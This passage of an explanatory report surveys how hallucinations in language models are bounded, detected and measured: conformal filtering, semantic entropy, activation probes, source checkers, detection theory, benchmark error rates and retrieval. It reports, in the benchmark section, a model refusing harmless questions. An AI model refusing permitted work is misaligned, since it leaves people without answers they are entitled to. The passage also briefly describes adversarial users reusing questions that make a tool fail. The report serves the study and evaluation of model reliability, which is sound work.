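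The results were close to the targets on average, but individual results varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Each test used only about 25 new questions, so some of this variation would have occurred even with a perfect cut-off. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels by crowd workers.

An answer with no claims left counts as correct under this guarantee. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured how often the filtered answers still contained something, and whether they contained enough to answer the question. Giving the models suitable reference documents improved the original answers, but at high targets the filter still removed many correct claims and left some answers empty. Filtering also can't add a fact that the original answer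 lacked. Scoring the claims better helps, and small models trained to check whether a text supports a claim did this as well as language models or better, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

Removing claims can also damage the text. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) notes that filtered answers may be incomplete because claims often depend on each other, and that a language model asked to repair these answers may introduce new falsehoods. It proposes calibrating how the model generates answers instead of filtering them afterwards. In a chain of reasoning, a correct step may make no sense without an earlier one that the filter removed. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining steps to be coherent as well as factual.

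### Averages that hide a bad subgroup

A tool can meet a bound on average while failing badly on one kind of question. Suppose that 90% of the questions put to a company's assistant concern current products and 10% concern discontinued ones. If it gives wrong answers to 2% of the first kind and 32% of the second, its overall error rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%.

The company can truthfully promise a 5% error rate, although customers who ask about a discontinued product get a wrong answer almost a third of the time.

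Developers usually address this by setting a separate cut-off for each group, so that the guarantee holds within each one. This needs many more labelled questions. If a developer divides 999 calibration questions among 20 groups, each group has about 50. A 5% target then allows only one wrong answer in 50, or 2%, compared with 4.9% for the whole set, so the tool has to decline more often. In a group with fewer than 19 calibration questions, it can't answer at all, because (0 + 1)/(n + 1) is above 5% even if W is zero.

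The developer also has to know which groups matter, and the groups may overlap. Angelopoulos applies the stability method to this problem in predictions of reoffending, with groups defined by race and sex. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that adjusts for the characteristics and difficulty of each task. This method still guarantees the target on average and gives more even results across kinds of prompt, but it doesn't guarantee the target for each kind.

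### When the questions change

All these guarantees assume that the calibration questions and the new questions are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probability of any result. Questions drawn independently from the same source meet this condition. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) warns against quoting certified risk bounds without stating the assumption. In the example above, if a product recall led to half the questions being about discontinued products, the error rate would rise from 5% to 17% even though the tool had not changed. This is why Moon's cut-off let through too many wrong answers when it was moved from one set of trivia questions to another.

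A change to the tool has the same effect. The guarantee in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge* covers a "complete frozen pipeline", from generating the answer to checking it, so a new version of the model needs a new calibration. Chen and colleagues tested such a mismatch by calibrating on GPT-4's claims and then filtering Qwen3-4B's answers. The share of answers with no false claims sometimes fell below the target, especially on maths problems. Some scoring methods still met the target, but they removed many more correct claims and did not work as well with other models.

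In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced some of the correct claims in the answers with plausible false ones. As the proportion of false claims rose, factuality dropped sharply below the target. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration data raised it again. When they replaced a quarter of the test claims but only a tenth of the calibration claims, factuality still fell far short. When they replaced a quarter of both, the filter reached the target but left many more answers empty.

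Recalibration can restore a bound after the questions change, if the developer notices the change and can collect new labelled examples. Until then, the stated rate may be wrong. Recalibrating on a regular schedule shortens this period, but someone has to keep labelling recent questions.

Adversarial users are a harder problem because they choose questions to make the tool fail. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a particular question every time. All ten of its extra answers match the first, so the wrong answer gets the highest possible score. When questions arrive at random, the bound still holds, because the calibration set contains such errors in about the right proportion. But a user who finds such a question can ask it repeatedly or share it, and the tool will be wrong every time. Even if the developer adds the question to the next calibration set, the user can look for another.

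## The argument that errors can be detected after the model answers

A bound limits how many wrong answers reach users, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong. A detector gives each finished answer a suspicion score and flags those above a cut-off, so a person can check them or software can withhold them. The score may come from the model's repeated answers, its confidence, its internal activity or a comparison with a source. Conformal methods use similar scores to decide which answers to release.

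### What a detector is worth in use

Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and a detector flags 90% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones. It flags 140 answers, of which 45 are wrong and 95 are correct. Five errors remain among the 860 unflagged answers, so a reader who relies only on unflagged answers would see an error rate of about 0.6% instead of 5%.

About a third of the answers the detector flags are wrong, but that share depends on how often the model makes errors. The table shows the share for the same detector on models of different accuracy.

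| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% | 30 |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% | 5 |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% | 1 |

As a model becomes more accurate, a larger share of the answers a detector flags are false alarms, even if the detector works as well as before. A detector for a very accurate model therefore needs a much lower false alarm rate to be worth a reviewer's time.

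Researchers usually summarise a detector by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. A detector that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The AUROC summarises performance across all possible cut-offs, so a buyer also needs to know the rates of missed errors and false alarms at the cut-off the tool will use.

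### Agreement across repeated answers

A model that doesn't know an answer often gives a different one each time. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model may sometimes name the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call such arbitrary errors confabulations. Their method detects them in three steps:

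1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. A language model makes this judgement.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, which is high when the answers are spread over many meanings.

In the simplest version, p is the share of answers in a group, and the entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all the groups. If seven answers give one date, two give another and one gives a third, the semantic entropy is

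−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats.

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. For ten answers, it ranges from zero, when they all have the same meaning, to ln 10, or 2.30 nats, when each has a different meaning. Ten wrong answers with the same meaning therefore also have zero entropy.

This version needs only the text of the answers, so it works on chatbots whose probabilities aren't available. Another version weights the answers by the probabilities the model gave them. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and datasets, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the exact wording, without grouping by meaning.

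The grouping of answers can go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others gave just 1998. The software put them in separate groups and predicted a confabulation, although the model's answer was correct.

Long answers take more work to check, because two biographies of the same person may differ just because they cover different events. The software therefore splits a long answer into claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and asks the model those questions several times.

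Neither semantic entropy nor the two-answer check in the *Nature* experiment can detect an error that the model makes consistently. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) links some consistent errors to misleading correlations in the training data. For example, if most people with a certain surname in the training text came from one country, a model might confidently give that nationality to everyone with the name. Detectors, including those that read a model's internal activity, performed worse as the researchers made such correlations stronger.

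Conflicting documents can also produce consistent errors. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested a filter that combined agreement among three answers, stability when the question was rephrased, and word overlap with the supplied text. On ten questions whose sources contradicted each other, the filter let through seven answers from GPT-4o when the model should have abstained. The model had picked one source's answer and repeated it, so all three signals were high. The test was small, but it shows why agreement is weak evidence when every answer draws on the same bad source.

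### The model's own estimate that it is right

Repeating every question ten times takes a lot of compute. Detection takes less if it uses the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer, which are available as soon as it has answered. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) tested this on six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86.

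The signal again missed wrong answers that the model gave confidently. In Asaria and colleagues' breakdown of the results, these made up 36% of all items. A stricter cut-off would catch some of them but would also flag more correct answers.

Software can also ask the model whether its answer is true, as Moon did, and use the probability of "true" as a score, a method called P(True). Farquhar and colleagues first gave the model several of its own answers to compare, along with some worked examples, and P(True) scored 0.698. It improved with larger models, but even with a large model, Llama-3.3-70B, it scored between 0.50 and 0.68 on six datasets in *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026).

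### Probes that read the model's activations

A language model computes thousands of intermediate numbers (activations) for each token. A probe is a small program trained to predict from these numbers whether an answer is wrong. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Probes run while the model is writing and add almost no computation, but using one requires access to the model's internals, and training one requires answers labelled right or wrong.

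In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. This probe also made small changes to the model; one that did not change the model scored 0.87. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the best probe caught 72% of the invented details in long answers and 95% of the wrong answers to trivia questions.

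Those rates are only as reliable as the labels they are based on. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the long answers with the help of web searches, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 84%. When the researchers planted known errors in passages from Wikipedia, the labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged details as errors. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for production use. When they made Llama-3.3-70B abstain whenever the probe's score was high, a meaningful reduction in errors meant losing about half of the correct answers.

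A harder problem is that a probe may learn the peculiarities of a dataset instead of a general sign of error. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) added trainable inputs to a model to make its activations easier to read. Their probes scored up to 0.88 on new questions from the training dataset, but between 0.52 and 0.63 when trained on two datasets and tested on a third.

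In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that a rule can score almost as well as a leading detector by identifying only the type of task. They studied RAGTruth, a collection of replies that models wrote from supplied material, with errors marked by people. In one of its three tasks, turning structured data into prose, 86% of one model's replies contained a hallucination, compared with about half of its replies to the other tasks. A rule that flagged every reply to that task and no others had an AUROC of 0.71, while the leading detector scored 0.73 to 0.75. Detectors moved from RAGTruth to another dataset performed close to random.

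HaluEval, a popular test built from pairs of correct and invented answers, has a similar flaw. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports probes with an AUROC of at least 0.997 on HaluEval's question-answering part. But Hussain and Kantarcioglu scored 0.98 on HaluEval by comparing the texts of the answers, without looking at the model. One of their probes fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely. A near-perfect score on HaluEval is therefore poor evidence that a detector will work on live answers.

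The paper compares 22 detectors and treats two datasets of freely written answers as more reliable than the others. On HaluBench, which covers questions from several fields, two probes trained on labelled answers scored 0.91. A comparison of texts still scored 0.77, so some of the probes' performance may also be an artefact. On RAGTruth, most methods did little better than chance. The paper gives the range for all methods as 0.43 to 0.57, but its detailed results include scores of 0.39 and 0.78.

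Better training labels help with this problem. If wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, for instance, a probe can score well by measuring length. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, removed this shortcut by adding the word "True" or "False" to each answer and training the probe to judge whether the word fitted. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so length alone could not predict the label. Probes trained only on trivia questions then scored 0.68 to 0.74 on questions from HaluEval, with answers the models wrote themselves, and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA's more obscure questions, where the lowest score is only a little better than guessing. They beat ordinary probes in five of six such transfers.

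### Checkers that compare a claim with a source

When a model answers from a document, a second program can check each claim against it. The main public test of such checkers is LLM-AggreFact, which has 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. People labelled each claim as supported or unsupported. Checkers are scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject, so a checker that accepts everything scores 50%.

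*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best score in November 2026 was about 79.5%. Their company's system and the leading single model, nimble-v4-max, had scores too close to separate. Scores vary widely with the material. The top systems all scored about 90% on one dataset but about 60% on ExpertQA.

Hobbs and Hinson's system has several models check each part of a claim and counts evidence against the claim only if two of them agree. On a sample of claims, it accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported ones than its strictest model did alone, but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones, so combining the models mostly exchanged one kind of mistake for another. Agreement was more useful for identifying supported claims. When two of the models were both highly confident that a claim was supported, they were right 98.7% of the time, but this happened for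 only a fifth of the claims.

Used alone, each of those two models caught about 67% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 11% of supported ones. The next table applies these rates, and those Obeso and colleagues measured on Llama-3.3-70B, to 1,000 items, 50 of which are wrong.

| Detector | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, long answers | 20 | 95 | 17% | 30 |
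| Best probe, long answers | 36 | 95 | 28% | 14 |
| Semantic entropy, trivia | 28 | 95 | 23% | 22 |
| Best probe, trivia | 47 | 95 | 33% | 3 |
| Single source checker | 34 | 105 | 24% | 16 |

The source checker was tested on different material, so its result can't be compared with the others in the table. Only the probe's result on trivia is as good as the detector's in the opening example, and the probe had been trained on the same kind of questions.

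A source checker also can't detect errors in the source itself. It would probably have passed Google's summary about eating rocks, because the satirical page supported it.

### What a detector can learn from correct examples

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether detection is possible in principle. Their detector has unlimited computing power and works under these assumptions:

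- Every statement is either true or false, and the set of true statements is one of a countable list of candidates that the detector can consult.
- The detector receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears.
- It can check whether the model is able to produce any given statement. There are no prompts.
- After each example, it says whether the model ever produces a falsehood. It succeeds if, from some point on, its verdict is always right.

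Karbasi et al. prove that a hallucination detector can exist only if a program, given the same examples as the detector, could work out which candidate language is the true one. This is impossible for most lists of candidate languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a program can learn to produce valid new strings for every such list, so in this setting detecting hallucinations is harder than avoiding them.

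For example, suppose the true statements are either all the whole numbers or only those up to an unknown limit, and the model can produce every whole number. An opponent shows the detector the number 1 over and over. The detector must eventually report that the model hallucinates, since 1 may be the only true statement. The opponent then shows 2 until the detector reports this again, then 3, and so on. If this continues forever, every whole number appears, so the model never hallucinated, yet the detector has wrongly reported that it did infinitely many times.

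Karbasi and colleagues use a different case, in which the true statements are the multiples of an unknown number, and say that detection is impossible there. This is a mistake, though it doesn't affect the theorem. The greatest common divisor of the examples the detector sees eventually equals the unknown number, and the detector can then check whether the model's statements are multiples of it.

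The obstacle disappears if the detector receives every possible statement marked true or false. The detector reports that the model doesn't hallucinate until it receives a false statement that the model can produce, and from then on it reports that the model does. This works for every countable list of candidates.

The positive result assumes that all the labels are correct and that every false statement eventually appears among them. It doesn't give the number of labels needed. Finding a labeled false statement that the model can produce proves that the model hallucinates, but no finite number of labels can prove that it doesn't, because the next label might reveal an error. Both theorems also concern whether a model ever errs, and current chatbots are already known to make errors. The theorems don't limit how well a detector can sort individual answers when some misses and false alarms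 are allowed, which is all that semantic entropy or a probe is meant to do.

The best detectors on HaluBench were all trained on labelled answers, which fits the theory. But labels from one dataset often did not improve detection on another, and no company can label every false statement its tool might produce.

### Fields with an exact checker

In some fields, a program can check an answer directly instead of estimating whether it is right. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel rejects a wrong proof however convincing it looks, so a model can make many attempts and keep one that passes.

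The kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement matches what its author meant. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a theorem about whole numbers that are both less than 3 and greater than 5. No such number exists, so any conclusion about them has a valid proof but is uninformative.

Models often mistranslate statements into Lean. Che and colleagues cite a test in which an agent based on GPT-5.2 translated 227 graduate-level statements. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but only 57.7% of all the translations were faithful to the original, so about a third of the accepted ones meant something else.

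ProofPatch helps reviewers by changing a statement slightly and having Lean check the result. If the proof still works without one of the theorem's conditions, for example, that condition may not belong there. In a test on 1,527 labelled statements, 88% to 96% of those flagged this way were unfaithful, depending on the type of evidence. A person still has to decide what the theorem was supposed to say.

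Even a correct review can become out of date. In one example, a function moves a number into a given range, and someone later reverses the order of two operations in its definition. Every proof still passes, but if the lower limit is 5 and the upper limit is 0, the function now turns 7 into 0 instead of 5. ProofPatch sends the affected theorems back to the reviewer, including two that never mention the function by name.

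### Whether human review catches what detectors miss

A reviewer who sees only flagged answers can't catch the errors a detector misses. In the opening example, about one in three of the 140 flagged answers contains an error, compared with one in 172 of the other 860. A random sample of 100 unflagged answers would have a 54% chance of containing no errors, so spot checks can help estimate how many errors a detector misses, but they won't catch most of those errors.

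Hobbs and Hinson report that in September 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, proposed a rule that would require a person to verify every cited authority and quotation in a filing prepared with generative AI before it is filed. This is a good use of human review because a lawyer can look up whether a case exists, though whether the case supports the argument is a matter of judgement.

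People often disagree about whether a claim is supported. In *EJAI* (2026), a study of an AI tool for debating the environmental effects of data centres, two researchers independently labelled each of 185 claims as supported or not. They agreed on 88.6% of the claims, but most of the claims were easy to accept. The published counts imply that, of the 28 claims at least one researcher flagged as unsupported, both flagged only seven.

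The same study compared AI judges with these reviewers. GPT-4o agreed with 90.0% of the human labels and GPT-6 Astra with 85.1%. A judge that accepted every claim would have agreed with 90.5%, so the agreement rate is a poor measure of whether a judge finds errors. GPT-4o flagged 3.8% of the claims, the human reviewers 9.5% on average, and GPT-6 Astra 13.5%. Some of GPT-6 Astra's extra flags may be errors that the reviewers missed and others may be false alarms, but the counts don't show which.

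Reviewers probably do better when they judge one sentence at a time. *Averaging Bias* (2026) finds that people's labels for whole summaries don't reliably reflect whether each sentence is faithful to the source. A summary with nine accurate sentences and one invented detail can easily seem acceptable as a whole.

Hobbs and Hinson warn that when a checker flags true statements, experts lose time and learn to ignore it. They also describe an AI-drafted message that their company sent out without anyone checking it. The message credited a lawyer with winning an appeal he had only written about, and their software later flagged the claim.

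None of these studies measured how many of a detector's misses a human reviewer finds. Reviewers are most likely to catch errors that a detector's design prevents it from catching, such as a wrong source or a formal proof of the wrong statement, if they check unflagged answers too and have something reliable to check against.

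## Whether measured error rates are approaching zero

Newer language models usually make fewer errors than older ones on the same test. But published error rates for leading models still ranged from zero to more than 60% in 2025 and 2026, mostly because the tests use different questions and different definitions of an error.

### Specialist questions answered from memory

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version of AA-Omniscience (1.1) has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Each model gets one attempt at each question and may decline to answer. GPT-5.6 Luna grades the replies.

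The company published guess rates ranging from 4% to 59% for four leading models in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). A model with accuracy a and guess rate g has an error rate of g × (1 − a), so a very accurate model can have a high guess rate and still make few errors.

The leaderboard also limits how accurate these four models can be. The net score is accuracy minus the error rate, so

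net score = a − g(1 − a), and a = (net score + g)/(1 + g).

Artificial Analysis ranks three settings of Claude Fable 5.2 highest, with net scores of 67, 65 and 64. Every other model's net score is therefore at most 64, which gives the limits below.

| | Guess rate | Highest possible accuracy | Error rate at that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% | 77% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% | 76% | 12% |
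| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% | 68% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 4% | 65% | 1% |

Lower accuracy would mean a higher error rate for each model. At 60% accuracy, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra would answer 24% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Argon's error rate can't exceed 4% at any accuracy, but the model fails to give a correct answer to at least a third of the questions. If it answered half of them correctly, it would get 2% of all the questions wrong, or about 4% of the questions it attempted. This is good evidence for OpenAI's argument that a capable model can avoid most errors by abstaining, which leaves many questions unanswered.

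Some very small models also guess rarely. LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates on the current version, at 8%. On the previous version, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. The rate also depends on how much reasoning the tester allows. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high.

### Easy questions asked repeatedly

A model that does well on specialist questions can still fail simple ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in 136 groups of four, each an original and three close variants, and more than half of the questions include an image.

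On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. Four people tried each original question without tools and were right 91% of the time. People also occasionally invented answers. Three of the four named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened, in a question the researchers discarded.

The study ran each question six times and used the results to estimate the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly in four runs, which takes 16 correct answers. The top five models averaged 86% on this measure. Small error rates add up over 16 answers, so a model with an independent 2% chance of error on each would get them all right only 72% of the time.

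GPT-6.2 Astra did better than that calculation suggests. It was right 97.8% of the time on single tries and got all 16 answers right in 92.4% of groups, because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. It answered 97.9% of questions correctly at least once in four tries, hardly more than on one try, so asking again after a wrong answer would rarely produce a right one. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to questions a model always failed and half to questions it failed only sometimes.

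About 73% of the wrong answers were visual perception errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow pointed. In another 8%, the model answered the familiar version of a riddle instead of the altered one, or accepted a false premise. Some failures were refusals rather than hallucinations. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of its runs, which the researchers scored as failures because the questions were harmless.

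### Long answers with citations

The highest recent error rates come from long answers on obscure subjects. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the model being tested had to cite sources for its factual claims.

For the first three subjects, software took up to five claims from each reply, looked up the cited sources and read their full text where it could. It counted a claim as hallucinated if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. For programming, it counted a whole reply as hallucinated if the code used an invented package, function or argument. The table shows averages across the four subjects.

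| | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search greatly reduced invented sources but left many claims unsupported. On research questions, the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share whose content the source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. With search, its overall hallucination rate on these questions was 29.6%, so about three-quarters of the remaining failures involved a real source that didn't back up the claim. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. Some hallucination rates rose slightly with search, from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and from 25.7% to 29.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 on programming.

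Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply appeared again later in the conversation. As the conversation went on, hallucination rates rose on the subjects that required citations but fell on programming, probably because the programming follow-up questions were narrower.

A true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination in this test, so the 30% figure is not the share of claims that were false. Unsupported but true additions also counted as hallucinations in Maynez and colleagues' study of summaries. Both models in the table have had several successors since February 2026, so the figure does not measure the best models now available.

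### Why the rates differ so much

Hallucination rates depend heavily on the subject, even for the same models. Fan and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the testing report published with the model in August 2025. On LongFact, a test of long answers, models in the GPT-5 family had a hallucination rate of around 1% without web browsing. On HalluHard, GPT-5's rate was 72%, or 65% with reasoning. LongFact covers topics that are well documented online, while HalluHard asks about details that seldom appear outside the original source and also requires a citation.

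A model may be most likely to guess about subjects that appear only rarely in its training text. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions about obscure artworks and research papers, some real and some invented. The models tended to decline the questions about invented works and answer wrongly about the real ones. The researchers suggest that a real but obscure work leaves a few traces in the training text, enough to prompt a guess.

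Error rates also differ in whether they are measured per claim or per answer. The rate per claim is much lower than the chance that a long answer contains an error. If 1% of claims are false and the errors are independent, an answer with 50 claims has a 39% chance of containing at least one error. If 30% of claims are false, an answer with only five claims has an 83% chance.

Accuracy scores can also mislead because they don't separate wrong answers from refusals. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.8% on Google's FACTS tests and concludes that it gets facts wrong about a third of the time, but that third may include refusals. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 30.6% on the questions it had to answer from memory, and it declined about a third of the questions in Kalai and colleagues' experiment. The overall score also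 obscures large differences between tasks. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% when it could search the web and 46.1% on questions about images.

Some tests report high error rates because their makers chose questions that models had failed. A model that answers 990 of 1,000 questions correctly would have an error rate of 100% on a test made up of the other ten. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, and they applied a similar rule to the variants. Most of the 18 models they later tested were not available at that stage, which reduces the effect of this selection. But the top five models' error rates of 2% to 4% still come from questions chosen to expose weaknesses, so their error rates on ordinary easy questions are probably lower.

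Selecting results from only the hardest tests can also make progress hard to see. *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks models' statements against a known artificial world, includes results for its 12 hardest settings, those in which at least five models had hallucination rates of 20% or more. The older model o3 had the lowest average rate in these settings, 15.5%, compared with 17.1% for GPT-5.5 and 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. The differences are small, and o3's rate ranged from zero to 31% across the settings. The ranking also shows little about how the models perform in the other settings.

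Graders make mistakes too, which matters more as models improve. Vectara, which sells AI search software, runs a leaderboard that measures how often models add unsupported material when they summarise a text. It uses an unpublished collection of articles, and has replaced the original collection with a harder one meant to challenge models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Vectara has also developed an automatic detector of unsupported summaries, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) examines the limits of such detectors and proposes a different grader, FaithJudge, a language model that is given hallucinations people have marked in other models' replies about the same article. FaithJudge agreed with human judgements notably more often than existing automatic methods did.

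False alarms put a lower limit on the rate such a test can report:

measured rate = true rate × share of errors caught + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate.

The source checkers that Hobbs and Hinson tested caught about 67% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 11% of supported ones. A grader with those rates would give a measured error rate of 13.8% for a model with a true rate of 5%, 11.6% for one with a true rate of 1%, and 11% for a perfect model. A fivefold improvement would therefore barely change the measured rate. The checkers' rates come from a test with difficult claims, so they are an illustration, not an estimate for Vectara's leaderboard.

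In HalluHard, the automatic judge agreed with human reviewers on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, and the two reviewers agreed with each other on 92.5%. Judging errors could therefore shift a measured rate of 30% by several points, but they can't account for most of it. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers their grader had marked wrong, and it flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct.

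### The trend on a fixed test

The clearest way to measure progress is to give old and new models the same questions. The table shows error rates on three tests. Some of these rates were calculated from published accuracy, guess rates and net scores.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, first version | GPT-5: 49% | Claude Fable 5.1: 24% |
| HalluHard, without web search | GPT-5 with reasoning: 65% | GPT-5.2 with reasoning: 54% |
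| Humanity's First Exam | Claude Fable 5.1: 12% | Claude Fable 5.2: 6% |
| Humanity's First Exam | GPT-6 Astra: 3.1% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 2.2% |

The last difference could be chance, but the others are substantial. When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The highest accuracy was 39%. On the same version of the test, Artificial Analysis later recorded 57% for GPT-5.5, and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 67%.

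Models have become less likely to guess as well as more accurate. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's guess rate was 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy was 4 points higher. It therefore gave at least 45% fewer wrong answers. Accuracy and guess rate don't always improve together. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that Grok 4 and GPT-5 were equally accurate, but Grok 4's guess rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%. GPT-5 therefore answered 49% of all questions incorrectly, compared with 39% for Grok 4.

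The trend is harder to follow across versions of a test, because test makers remove questions that most models can answer. Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience dropped such questions and added new ones, which lowered most models' scores. Artificial Analysis warns against directly comparing the two versions. Claude Fable 5.2's error rate on the new version is about 12%, half of Claude Fable 5.1's on the old one. The change of questions probably doesn't explain this improvement, since the new questions are harder for most models. But published error rates can stay high for years while models improve, if test makers keep replacing tests with harder ones.

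### Whether any test shows a floor

If there were a floor, one would expect successive models to level off at the same error rate on a fixed test, even after someone had corrected the mistakes in its answers and grading. None of these tests shows that pattern so far. (Kalai and Vempala's floor for calibrated base models need not appear in them, because the tests measure assistants.)

Measured error rates come closest to zero on SimpleQA, but faulty questions at least partly limit how high a model can score. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1% of the questions correctly, and that an estimated 3% or so of the questions are faulty. A model that was always right might therefore score only about 97%, and further gains on SimpleQA would provide little evidence about hallucination.

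Visual errors in Humanity's First Exam do not seem to have reached a floor, since newer models make fewer of them on the same images. GPT-6 Astra got all 16 answers right in 74% of the vision groups, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 90%. Letting a model reason for longer barely reduces these errors, however. Going from low to high effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's share of fully correct groups from 67% to 70% on vision, compared with 55% to 98% on maths and rule-following.

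On at least one test, a model has made no errors. AIMultiple's *AI Hallucination* describes 204 questions based on financial articles published after the models' training data ended, with the relevant material at different positions in a longer text. Claude Fable 5, running as an agent, answered all 204 correctly, while GPT-5.4-mini got only about a third right when the material was in the middle. By the rule for error-free tests, this result supports the claim that Claude Fable 5's error rate on similar questions is below about 1.5%.

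## Whether access to source documents removes the problem, and what sellers have claimed

In AIMultiple's test, on which Claude Fable 5 made no mistakes, each question came with a text that contained the answer. Retrieval is meant to give a model similar help in everyday use by finding relevant documents and adding them to the prompt. Some companies have told lawyers that retrieval prevents hallucination.

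### The case for retrieval

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare retrieval to an open-book exam. A model that works from memory may give a plausible but wrong year for an obscure court case, while a model with retrieval can copy the year from a legal database. Retrieval therefore helps with limited memory and with facts that are rare in the training text, two causes of error that appear in the mathematical arguments. A company can also update the database without retraining the model, and users can check the answer against the source.

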